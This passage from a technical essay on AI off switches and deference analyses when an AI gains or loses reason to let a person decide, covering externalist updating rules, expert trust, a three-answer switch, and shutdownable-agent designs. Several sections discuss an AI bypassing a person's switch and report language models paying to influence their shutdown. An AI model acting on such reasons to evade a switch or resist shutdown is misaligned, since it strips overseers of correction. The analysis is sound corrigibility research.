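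Refinement also handles evidence that can only reassure the AI. In the example about Alice's words and tone, an AI that confirmed her tone but not her words would conclude that her words were misleading and stay off. It would act only when her approval was real, so listening would be worth 0.99 instead of −0.51.

Matthias Hild and Miriam Schoenfield have each defended an update rule of this kind. Under this rule, an agent whose total evidence is e conditionalizes on the proposition that e is its total evidence, written T(e). An agent has exactly one body of total evidence in each state, so these propositions form a partition even when the pieces of evidence overlap.

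Schoenfield's argument concerns accuracy, meaning how close an agent's probabilities are to the truth. An agent choosing a rule in advance should expect this rule to do best on any reasonable measure of accuracy. Much as in Good's proof, this is because within each cell of the partition, the agent expects to be most accurate if it uses probabilities conditional on that cell. Ahmed and Salow note that Aaron Bronfman also argued that ordinary conditionalization can fail to maximise expected accuracy in cases like the clock.

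### Does the rule assume what the case denies?

In the clock example, the rule would make the viewer certain of the hand's exact position. Schwarz's *Evidential externalism and evidence of irrationality* grants that this would be better than remaining unsure, but finds it natural to think that the viewer's eyesight is too poor to do it reliably. According to Schwarz, Bronfman raised a similar doubt about whether agents who do not know their total evidence can adopt a rule of conditionalizing on it.

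The same problem arises in the air-conditioning example. The AI's estimate of the room can be off by one step, but each of the five states gives it a different range of possibilities. Refinement would therefore make the estimate exact and raise the value of looking from 1.6 to 1.8, even though the sensor is no better.

*Updating for Externalists*, by J. Dmitri Gallow, argues that the rule gives up the idea that evidence is inexact. If it is rational for an agent to become certain of T(e), then the agent has learned T(e), not e, with certainty. The propositions it could learn in this sense form a partition, and the rule is just ordinary conditionalization on the one it learns.

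Anyone who holds that evidence really overlaps must therefore choose between conditionalizing and maximising expected accuracy. In *Accurate Updating*, Schultheis finds that the usual argument for this dilemma relies on assumptions that externalists reject, but argues that the dilemma is real.

Das objects instead that Schoenfield's rule requires people to ignore evidence. In the wall example, if someone learns only that the wall is red, the rule makes them certain that it is not red sandalwood, because otherwise they would have learned that too. Das argues that learning the wall is red should make red sandalwood more likely. This may be a good objection to the rule as an account of what evidence supports, but it matters less for an AI that needs only to choose well, since the conclusion it reaches by following the rule is correct.

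### Allowing for mistakes in updating

*Updating for Externalists* offers a rule for agents who may fail to update as they planned. It describes someone in a room with a screen and four buttons arranged in a circle. The screen shows a number, and the person tries to press the matching button. Their hands shake, so they sometimes press a neighbouring button, and they can't tell when they have. They must decide in advance how each button will change their probabilities.

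If button 2 made them certain that the screen had shown 2, they would be certain of a falsehood whenever they pressed it by mistake. The proposed rule allows for this. Let U(e) be the proposition that the agent has made the update meant for evidence e, whether or not e was its evidence. After making that update, the agent's probability for a claim X should be

the sum, over every possible piece of evidence f, of p(X | T(f)) × p(T(f) | U(e)).

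Suppose the person presses the right button 80% of the time and each neighbouring one 10% of the time. After pressing button 2, they should assign a probability of 0.8 to the screen having shown 2, and 0.1 each to 1 and 3.

An AI that read Alice's state this reliably would stop after the update meant for state 2 and act after the one meant for state 1. Looking would then be worth as much as the best plan when q is 0.8. Ye shows that in a version of Gallow's approach where agents conditionalize on U(e), they always want to follow the plan that looked best beforehand.

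The rule also prevents biased inquiry. The agent's expected later probability for X is the sum of its possible later probabilities, each weighted by p(U(e)). This equals the sum of p(X | T(f)) × p(T(f)), which is the agent's present probability for X, so the agent cannot expect to become more confident in X.

The AI's certainties can still overlap under this rule. After the update meant for state 2, it can rule out only state 4. But it gives the remaining states equal probability only if its updates are right a third of the time, and in that case looking is worth 0.23. The loss of 0.5 arose because the AI spread its beliefs evenly even though its impressions were always centred on the truth, a combination this rule prevents.

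This protection depends on the AI, or its designers, knowing how often it makes each mistake. Gallow also has no advice for agents who might end up with probabilities they had not planned to adopt in any circumstance, as a machine with an unforeseen fault could.

In *Updating Without Evidence*, Isaacs and Russell (2022) also consider agents who do not reliably carry out their plans for what to believe. For example, someone who plans to be fully confident of every truth will probably end up fully confident of some falsehoods. If an agent's beliefs respond perfectly to certain facts, those facts can serve as evidence in the usual way, and planning to conditionalize on them maximises expected accuracy. Isaacs and Russell extend this kind of justification to some agents whose beliefs do not respond perfectly to any informative fact. Schwarz reports that they prove their proposed models optimal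 for expected accuracy.

Schwarz also draws on their discussion to argue that facts to which beliefs respond perfectly must form a partition. Suppose an AI has one set of beliefs whenever Alice is in state 1, 2 or 3, and a different set whenever she is in state 2, 3 or 4. In state 2 it would need both sets, which is impossible. Its beliefs must therefore respond to which combination of these facts holds, and each state fits only one combination.

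Schwarz allows one exception, in which an agent's beliefs might always match its evidence even though it does not know what it believes. The AI in the four-position case is such an agent. Its probability that Alice approves is 1/3 in states 1 and 3 and 2/3 in states 2 and 4. But a program can usually read its own stored numbers. If the AI knew how it had arrived at them, it could infer from a stored value of 2/3 that Alice objects.

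### What each repair demands of the AI and of Alice

| Repair | What the AI needs | What Alice needs | Value in the four-position case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A binding switch, as Conditionality recommends | To leave the switch alone | To answer exactly | 0.6 |
| A resolute plan based on her face | Acts that vary with its impressions, and no reconsidering | Nothing | 0.6 |
| Conditionalizing on which evidence it received | To identify its evidence without error | Nothing | 0.6 |
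| Allowing for errors in updating | To know its own error rates | Nothing | 0.38 if it is right 80% of the time |

Repairs that help the AI read Alice's face also weaken its reason to ask her. If it doesn't look at her face, it will defer to her as long as she is wrong no more than about 45% of the time. If it reads her state correctly 80% of the time and allows for its mistakes, it will ask her after every impression only if she is wrong less than about 17% of the time. If it can identify her state exactly, any chance that she will answer wrongly is a reason not to ask. These repairs restore Good's theorem, which supports only advisory deference.

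The binding switch avoids this problem by making the AI's perception irrelevant, but it then relies entirely on Alice's. Suppose she is as unsure of her own state as the AI was and can rule out only the opposite state. If she approves whenever the plan seems good for her on balance, she will approve it in states 2 and 4, where it is bad for her, and reject it in states 1 and 3, where it is good. Even though the switch works perfectly, the result is −0.5, the same as when the AI looked at her face and decided for itself.

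Changing her rule for unclear cases does not recover the 0.6. In every state, she considers both good and bad outcomes possible. She therefore never approves under the cautious rule, which makes deferring worth 0, and never rejects under the permissive rule, which makes deferring worth 0.1.

Alice's answer would still be exact evidence for the AI. If it knew that she always answered wrongly, it could earn 0.6 by doing the opposite of what she said. A binding switch prevents this by design.

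How exactly Alice must judge the state depends on how quickly her preferences change from one state to the next. In the air-conditioning example, a switch she controls would be worth 1.8 if she could judge the room exactly and 1.6 if she could judge it only to within one step.

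## Repairs that depend on whom the AI trusts and how the switch is used

The value of a binding switch depends on the judgement of the person who holds it, and Alice may doubt her own judgement. Philosophers have studied the more general question of when to rely on an expert who is unsure of their own expertise. They use "expert" for anyone whose opinions one has reason to use in place of one's own. For the AI, Alice is a candidate expert on what is good for her.

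### Why matching an expert's opinions asks too much

The natural rule for deferring to an expert, which philosophers call *Reflection*, is to adopt the expert's opinions once you learn them. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) explain why this rule fails for a *modest* expert, one who isn't certain that their own opinions are the expert ones.

One of their examples carries over to Alice. Suppose a plan either suits her or doesn't, and the AI thinks both equally likely. Alice is 90% confident that the plan suits her if it does, and 20% confident if it doesn't. She is modest because, even when she is 90% confident, she gives a 10% probability to the case in which 20% would be the right confidence.

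If an AI knew all this and learned that she was 90% confident, it would become certain that the plan suited her, since she is that confident only when it does. Under Reflection, the AI would be only 90% confident. It still has every reason to let her decide, because her opinion is closer to the truth than its own whether or not the plan suits her.

This clash arises whenever Alice is modest, meaning that she is not certain her own opinions are the expert ones. Anyone who supposes that they are is certain of it under that supposition, so that person and Alice cannot agree about everything.

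A popular weaker rule is to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning that their own opinions were the expert ones. Dorst and colleagues show that this rule is too permissive. Suppose Alice is 20% confident that the plan suits her when it does, and 80% confident when it doesn't. If she learned that her opinions were the expert ones, she could work out which case she was in, so the AI can satisfy the rule. But her actual opinions are always misleading, and the AI would do better to ignore them.

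Dorst had earlier proposed a rule between the two, called *Trust*, which says that someone who learns that an expert's probability for a claim is at least t should also give the claim a probability of at least t. Learning this lower bound rules out only the less confident opinions, so it can never count against the claim if the expert tends to be more confident when the claim is true. Learning the exact probability can still count against the claim, because it may be lower than one would expect from an expert if the claim were true.

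### From claims to quantities

Trust concerns the probabilities of claims, but a decision also depends on how much is at stake. Gallow's *Local and Global Deference* discusses an example from Haim Gaifman that shows why this matters. Three states are arranged in a circle, and in each state an expert gives a probability of one half to the true state and one half to the next. Someone who considers the three states equally likely will agree with this expert about every claim taken on its own. For example, the expert gives "state 1 or 2" a probability of one half only in states 2 and 3, and the claim is true in state 2 but false in state 3.

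Now let Alice be the expert and give her an off switch. The payoffs are invented.

| State | Value of the plan to her | States she considers possible | Value of the plan, as she sees it | Her answer | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1, 2 | 0.5 | Approves | −1 |
| 2 | +2 | 2, 3 | −0.5 | Rejects | 0 |
| 3 | −3 | 3, 1 | −2 | Rejects | 0 |

She approves only when the plan is bad for her. Letting her decide is worth −1/3, so the AI would do better to switch itself off, even though it agrees with her about every claim.

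Gallow proves that circles like this are the only cases in which matching an expert claim by claim differs from matching all their opinions at once, and considers the difference philosophically negligible. The difference between trusting an expert's claims and trusting their decisions is larger. Dorst extended Trust to conditional probabilities and conjectured that this stronger rule would guarantee good decisions, but Dorst and colleagues later found a counterexample. It has three states, in which an option is worth 29, −3 or −13. The expert favours the option in every state, but someone who satisfies the stronger rule gives it an expected value of −0.26.

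Their solution is to apply the rule to quantities. Let X be any quantity that depends on the state, such as the value of a plan. The AI has *total trust* in Alice if, for every X and every number t,

E(X | Alice's estimate of X is at least t) ≥ t,

where E is the AI's own expectation. In the circle, this fails when X is the value of the plan and t is 0, because the plan is worth −1 whenever Alice's estimate of it is at least 0.

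Dorst and colleagues prove that the AI totally trusts Alice exactly when, for every decision, it expects to do at least as well by choosing with her probabilities as with its own.

One half of the proof shows that if total trust fails, there is some decision the AI would rather make itself than leave to Alice. Suppose total trust fails for some X and t, so that the AI expects X to be worth less than t, given that Alice's estimate of X is at least t. Suppose also that Alice can choose between X and a sure payment slightly less than t. If the payment is close enough to t, she will choose X exactly when her estimate of it is at least t. The AI expects X to be worth less than the payment in those cases, so it would rather take the payment every time than let her choose. The other half shows that if there is any decision the AI would rather make itself, total trust fails for some quantity.

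Total trust in Alice is also equivalent to expecting her estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Dorst and colleagues' account of which experts deserve total trust generalises Geanakoplos's theorem about when free information is harmless.

### How much trust an off switch needs

An off switch puts only one kind of decision in Alice's hands. Suppose she approves a plan when her estimate of U is at least 0 and rejects it otherwise. The two-part test for binding deference then becomes

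E(U | her estimate is at least 0) ≥ 0 and E(U | her estimate is below 0) ≤ 0.

The AI needs to trust Alice only about whether one quantity is above or below one threshold, whichever she judges it to be. It need not trust her about how good a good plan is.

Suppose she always thinks a good hotel is twice as good for her as it is, and a bad one twice as bad. If U is uniform between −10 and 90, she still rejects exactly the bad hotels, so deferring to her is worth 40.5, the same as if she were infallible. But the AI does not totally trust her. If she could also choose a second hotel that she correctly valued at 80, she would choose the first whenever it was worth at least 40, because she would value it at 80 or more. It would then be worth 65 on average, so letting her choose would be worth 72.5, while picking the second hotel for her would be worth 80.

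*Deference and Delegation*, a series of online posts based on Dorst and colleagues' paper, develops this idea of *local* trust, which covers some questions but not others. Dorst and colleagues give the example of a weather forecaster, whom people rely on about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. (Gallow uses "local" differently, to mean matching an expert one claim at a time.)

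An AI can have reason to trust Alice's judgment of some plans but not others, even when the only question is what she wants. In the four-position case, where she could rule out only the state opposite her own, the plan was good in states 1 and 3, and she approved it exactly when it was bad for her. If another plan is worth 1.2 in states 1 and 2 and −1 in states 3 and 4, she will judge it correctly every time with the same evidence, and deferring to her is worth 0.6. A good record on one kind of plan is therefore weak evidence that she will judge another kind correctly.

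Total trust explains when an AI would want Alice to decide, but it does not improve her answers. In the hotel case, with an error rate of 2%, a hotel she rejects is still worth 2.8 to her on average, so the AI does not trust her rejections. Designers can, however, change the set of answers she may give.

### A switch with three answers

An ordinary switch forces Alice to treat every unclear case as a "yes" or a "no". *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* describes a related problem for people whose values conflict. If they are forced to choose between options they cannot compare, they may choose differently from one day to the next. They then look error-prone to an AI even if they are perfectly rational, and an AI that is certain of their utilities has reason to bypass them. The paper proves that deferring to a rational person is never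 a dominated choice if that person can instead declare the options incomparable. It criticises the usual method of collecting preferences to train language models for not allowing that answer.

The same idea can help with margins for error. The design below and its proof are newly derived, not taken from the literature. Alice says "yes" only when she knows the plan is good for her, says "no" only when she knows it is bad, and otherwise stays silent. The AI must go ahead after a "yes" and switch off after a "no", but after silence it uses its own judgement.

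**If Alice follows these rules, the three-answer switch is never worse than acting or switching off, whatever the AI's prior and whatever her margin for error.** Write Y for "yes", N for "no" and S for silence. The switch is worth

p(Y) E(U | Y) + max(p(S) E(U | S), 0),

because after silence the AI either acts or stops, whichever it expects to be better. Nobody can know something false, so E(U | Y) cannot be negative and E(U | N) cannot be positive. Both terms above are therefore at least 0, which is the value of switching off. Subtracting the value of acting leaves

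[max(p(S) E(U | S), 0) − p(S) E(U | S)] − p(N) E(U | N).

The bracket cannot be negative, and taking away p(N) E(U | N) cannot lower the total, so the switch is worth at least as much as acting. (An answer with no probability contributes nothing.)

The cautious rule guarantees only that deferring is no worse than switching off, and the permissive rule guarantees only that deferring is no worse than acting. With the three-answer switch, deferring is no worse than either option, because its value is always the larger of its values under the two rules.

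In the hotel case with a margin of 20, Alice says "yes" to hotels worth at least 20. These have probability 0.7 and an average value of 55, so they contribute 38.5 to the expected value. She is silent about the rest, which have probability 0.3 and an average value of 5. The assistant books them, adding 1.5. The total is 40, the same as booking without asking. If silence meant "off", the total would be only 38.5, so the assistant would have reason to bypass her.

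The table compares this case with three others. In the second, the AI expects the hotel to be bad. The last two are the earlier examples of a job abroad.

| Case | Alice's margin | Best choice without asking | Silence means "no" | Silence means "yes" | AI decides after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel, U from −10 to 90 | 20 | 40 | 38.5 | 40 | 40 |
| Hotel, U from −90 to 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
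| Job worth 45 if she settles, −5 if not | 5 | 40 | 38.25 | 40.25 | 40.25 |
| Job worth 5 if she settles, −40 if not | 5 | 0.5 | 4.25 | 2.5 | 4.25 |

The AI accepts the first job after silence but turns down the second. No fixed meaning for silence would do as well in both.

The switch also gives the AI a reason to help Alice understand what she wants. With a smaller margin, Alice says "yes" to some good plans and "no" to some bad ones that she would otherwise have stayed silent about, and neither change can lower the switch's value. A smaller margin can make other kinds of decisions worse, as in the air-conditioning example, where an AI with a margin of two did better than one with a margin of one.

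The proof holds whatever the reason for Alice's silence. Even if she were asleep or had never received the question, the AI would have no reason to disable the switch. A separate button for "I can't tell" would still be an improvement, because the AI could then tell whether Alice was unsure or hadn't seen the question.

### Discretion and false certainty

The main drawback is that Alice loses control of unclear cases. Suppose the hotel is worth −8 to her and her margin is 20. She cannot know that it is bad, so she is silent. An assistant that believes the value is between −10 and 90 books the hotel, while one that believes it is between −90 and 10 does not. The designers therefore need to give the AI a good prior for every case Alice cannot settle, which was unnecessary when she was infallible.

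For hotels, the damage is small, because a bad hotel that she cannot tell is bad harms her by at most the width of her margin. The damage can be much larger when options that feel similar to her differ greatly in value. Designers could make silence mean "off" for plans that are hard to reverse. This would protect her from an overconfident AI that cannot get around the switch, but it can also give an overconfident AI a reason to try to get around it, as the first row of the table shows.

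The three-answer switch also loses value when people think they know something but don't. With a margin of 5 in the hotel case, the switch is worth about 40.4, a gain of less than 0.4 over booking outright. If Alice says "no" to just 1% of the hotels she would normally approve, she loses about 0.4, which wipes out the gain. With a margin of 20, the switch only ties with booking, so any mistake of this kind gives the assistant a reason to bypass her.

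The third answer removes the errors people make when they have to answer despite their doubts, but not the errors they make with confidence. Someone who thinks of herself as frugal may be wrongly sure that she would dislike an expensive hotel, so she will not use the third answer. The AI still needs to trust her clear answers at the threshold of zero.

### Agents with no preference about when they shut down

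Other designs do not depend on the AI learning anything from the person's answer. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST). A trajectory is a complete course of events up to shutdown. Such an agent may prefer one ten-hour trajectory to another, but it has no preference between a ten-hour trajectory and a five-hour one.

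These preferences are *incomplete*, which is different from indifference. An agent that was indifferent between two trajectories would choose either one if it became slightly better, but an agent with incomplete preferences can still lack a preference after a small improvement, so it has no reason to spend resources to get one and not the other. Thornley proves that POST, together with other conditions, implies Neutrality+. In its basic form, neutrality means that the agent never spends resources to make one trajectory length more likely than another. Resisting shutdown usually takes some resources, so a neutral agent would not do it.

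Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of training in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. Their reward shrinks when an agent keeps choosing trajectories of the same length, which encourages it to vary the length at random. They trained agents in simple grid worlds, as well as two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then tested the language models in an unfamiliar setting where the models could pay to influence when shutdown occurred.

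| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before and after | Share of prompts where this was the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.62 → 0.30 | 0.59 → 0.01 |
| Llama | 0.42 → 0.23 | 0.53 → 0.00 |

The last column overstates how successful the training was. A model that picks its actions at random according to these probabilities would still accept a loss about a quarter of the time to influence its shutdown, whereas a neutral agent never would.

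The design also reduces performance. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes a grid world where an agent collects coins and can press a button that makes the game longer. An ordinary agent presses it when doing so yields more coins, but a neutral agent is as likely to choose the short game as the long one. If the short game yields one coin and the long game yields 101, the neutral agent collects 51 on average. Thorstad points out that the loss has no upper limit, and that Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness leaves it out because it compares the agent only with the best it could have done in a game of the same length.

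Another drawback of neutrality follows from its definition. If Alice's off switch broke, a neutral agent would give up nothing to repair it, since a repair would make shorter trajectories more likely. By contrast, an assistant in the hotel case that was unsure what an infallible Alice wanted would give up as much as 0.5 in payoff for a working switch.

Thorstad doubts that such drawbacks are necessary. Thornley had argued for the design with a theorem, published in 2024, that an agent will try to prevent its shutdown if it expects to do better by staying on. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down is evidence that staying on could be disastrous, and that an agent that cares about people will take this evidence into account. Similarly, a dog may drop something disgusting when told to, even if it would rather eat it. Thorstad's criticism of the theorem is fair, but it returns to the original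 off-switch argument, which requires shutdown requests to carry reliable information.

### Ranking deference above the task

Another approach keeps the AI's preferences complete but makes obedience a separate objective that outranks the task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* explains why a large bonus for obeying would not be enough. If the possible results of a task differ in value by up to 100, a bonus of more than 100 would ensure that the AI never gained by ignoring a shutdown order during that task. With ten such tasks at stake, the bonus would have to exceed 1,000, and no finite bonus is large enough for every number of tasks. An infinite bonus would leave the AI unable to compare two ways of doing a task, since both would have infinite value.

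The paper's solution is a *lexicographic* ranking, in which the AI first compares its options by whether they comply with the shutdown instruction and considers the task only to break ties. Whether an option complies depends on what the person has said, so the AI has no reason to shut itself down unless told to.

Strict rankings work badly for vague or uncertain rules. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so an AI that ranked "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive to fetch a coffee. The paper argues that "shut down when told" is clear enough to avoid most of this trouble, as long as shutdown leaves things in a safe state. It also assumes that people make errors about the task and not about the shutdown instruction. But a person can give a clear instruction and still be wrong about what is good for them.

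*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks five objectives, from highest to lowest: deferring to the person, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. Waiting for approval scores +1 on deference, while acting alone or switching off scores −1. The AI therefore asks whenever it can, however little it expects to learn. The paper also proves that if the AI's objectives or planning are slightly inaccurate, the probability of a violation in a single round grows at most in proportion to the inaccuracy.

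Asking every time lowers the expected payoff when the person's answers are wrong too often, as in the hotel case, or poorly informed, as in the file-deletion game. In that game, honest communication would more than make up the loss.

The same paper proves that an AI can accept correction and still do harm on average. It rules this out when shutting down is not itself harmful and the person is *vigilant*, meaning that they switch the AI off whenever the action looks worse than shutdown given what they have observed and been told. Like Good's theorem, this guarantee requires exact evidence, in the sense that the person's possible observations must form a partition.

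In the original four-position case, Alice does not meet that condition if she can rule out only the opposite state. She is vigilant by her own standard, since she stops the plan whenever it looks bad to her. But an AI that ranked deference first would ask her every time and get the same −0.5 as before, whereas never running the plan would give it 0.
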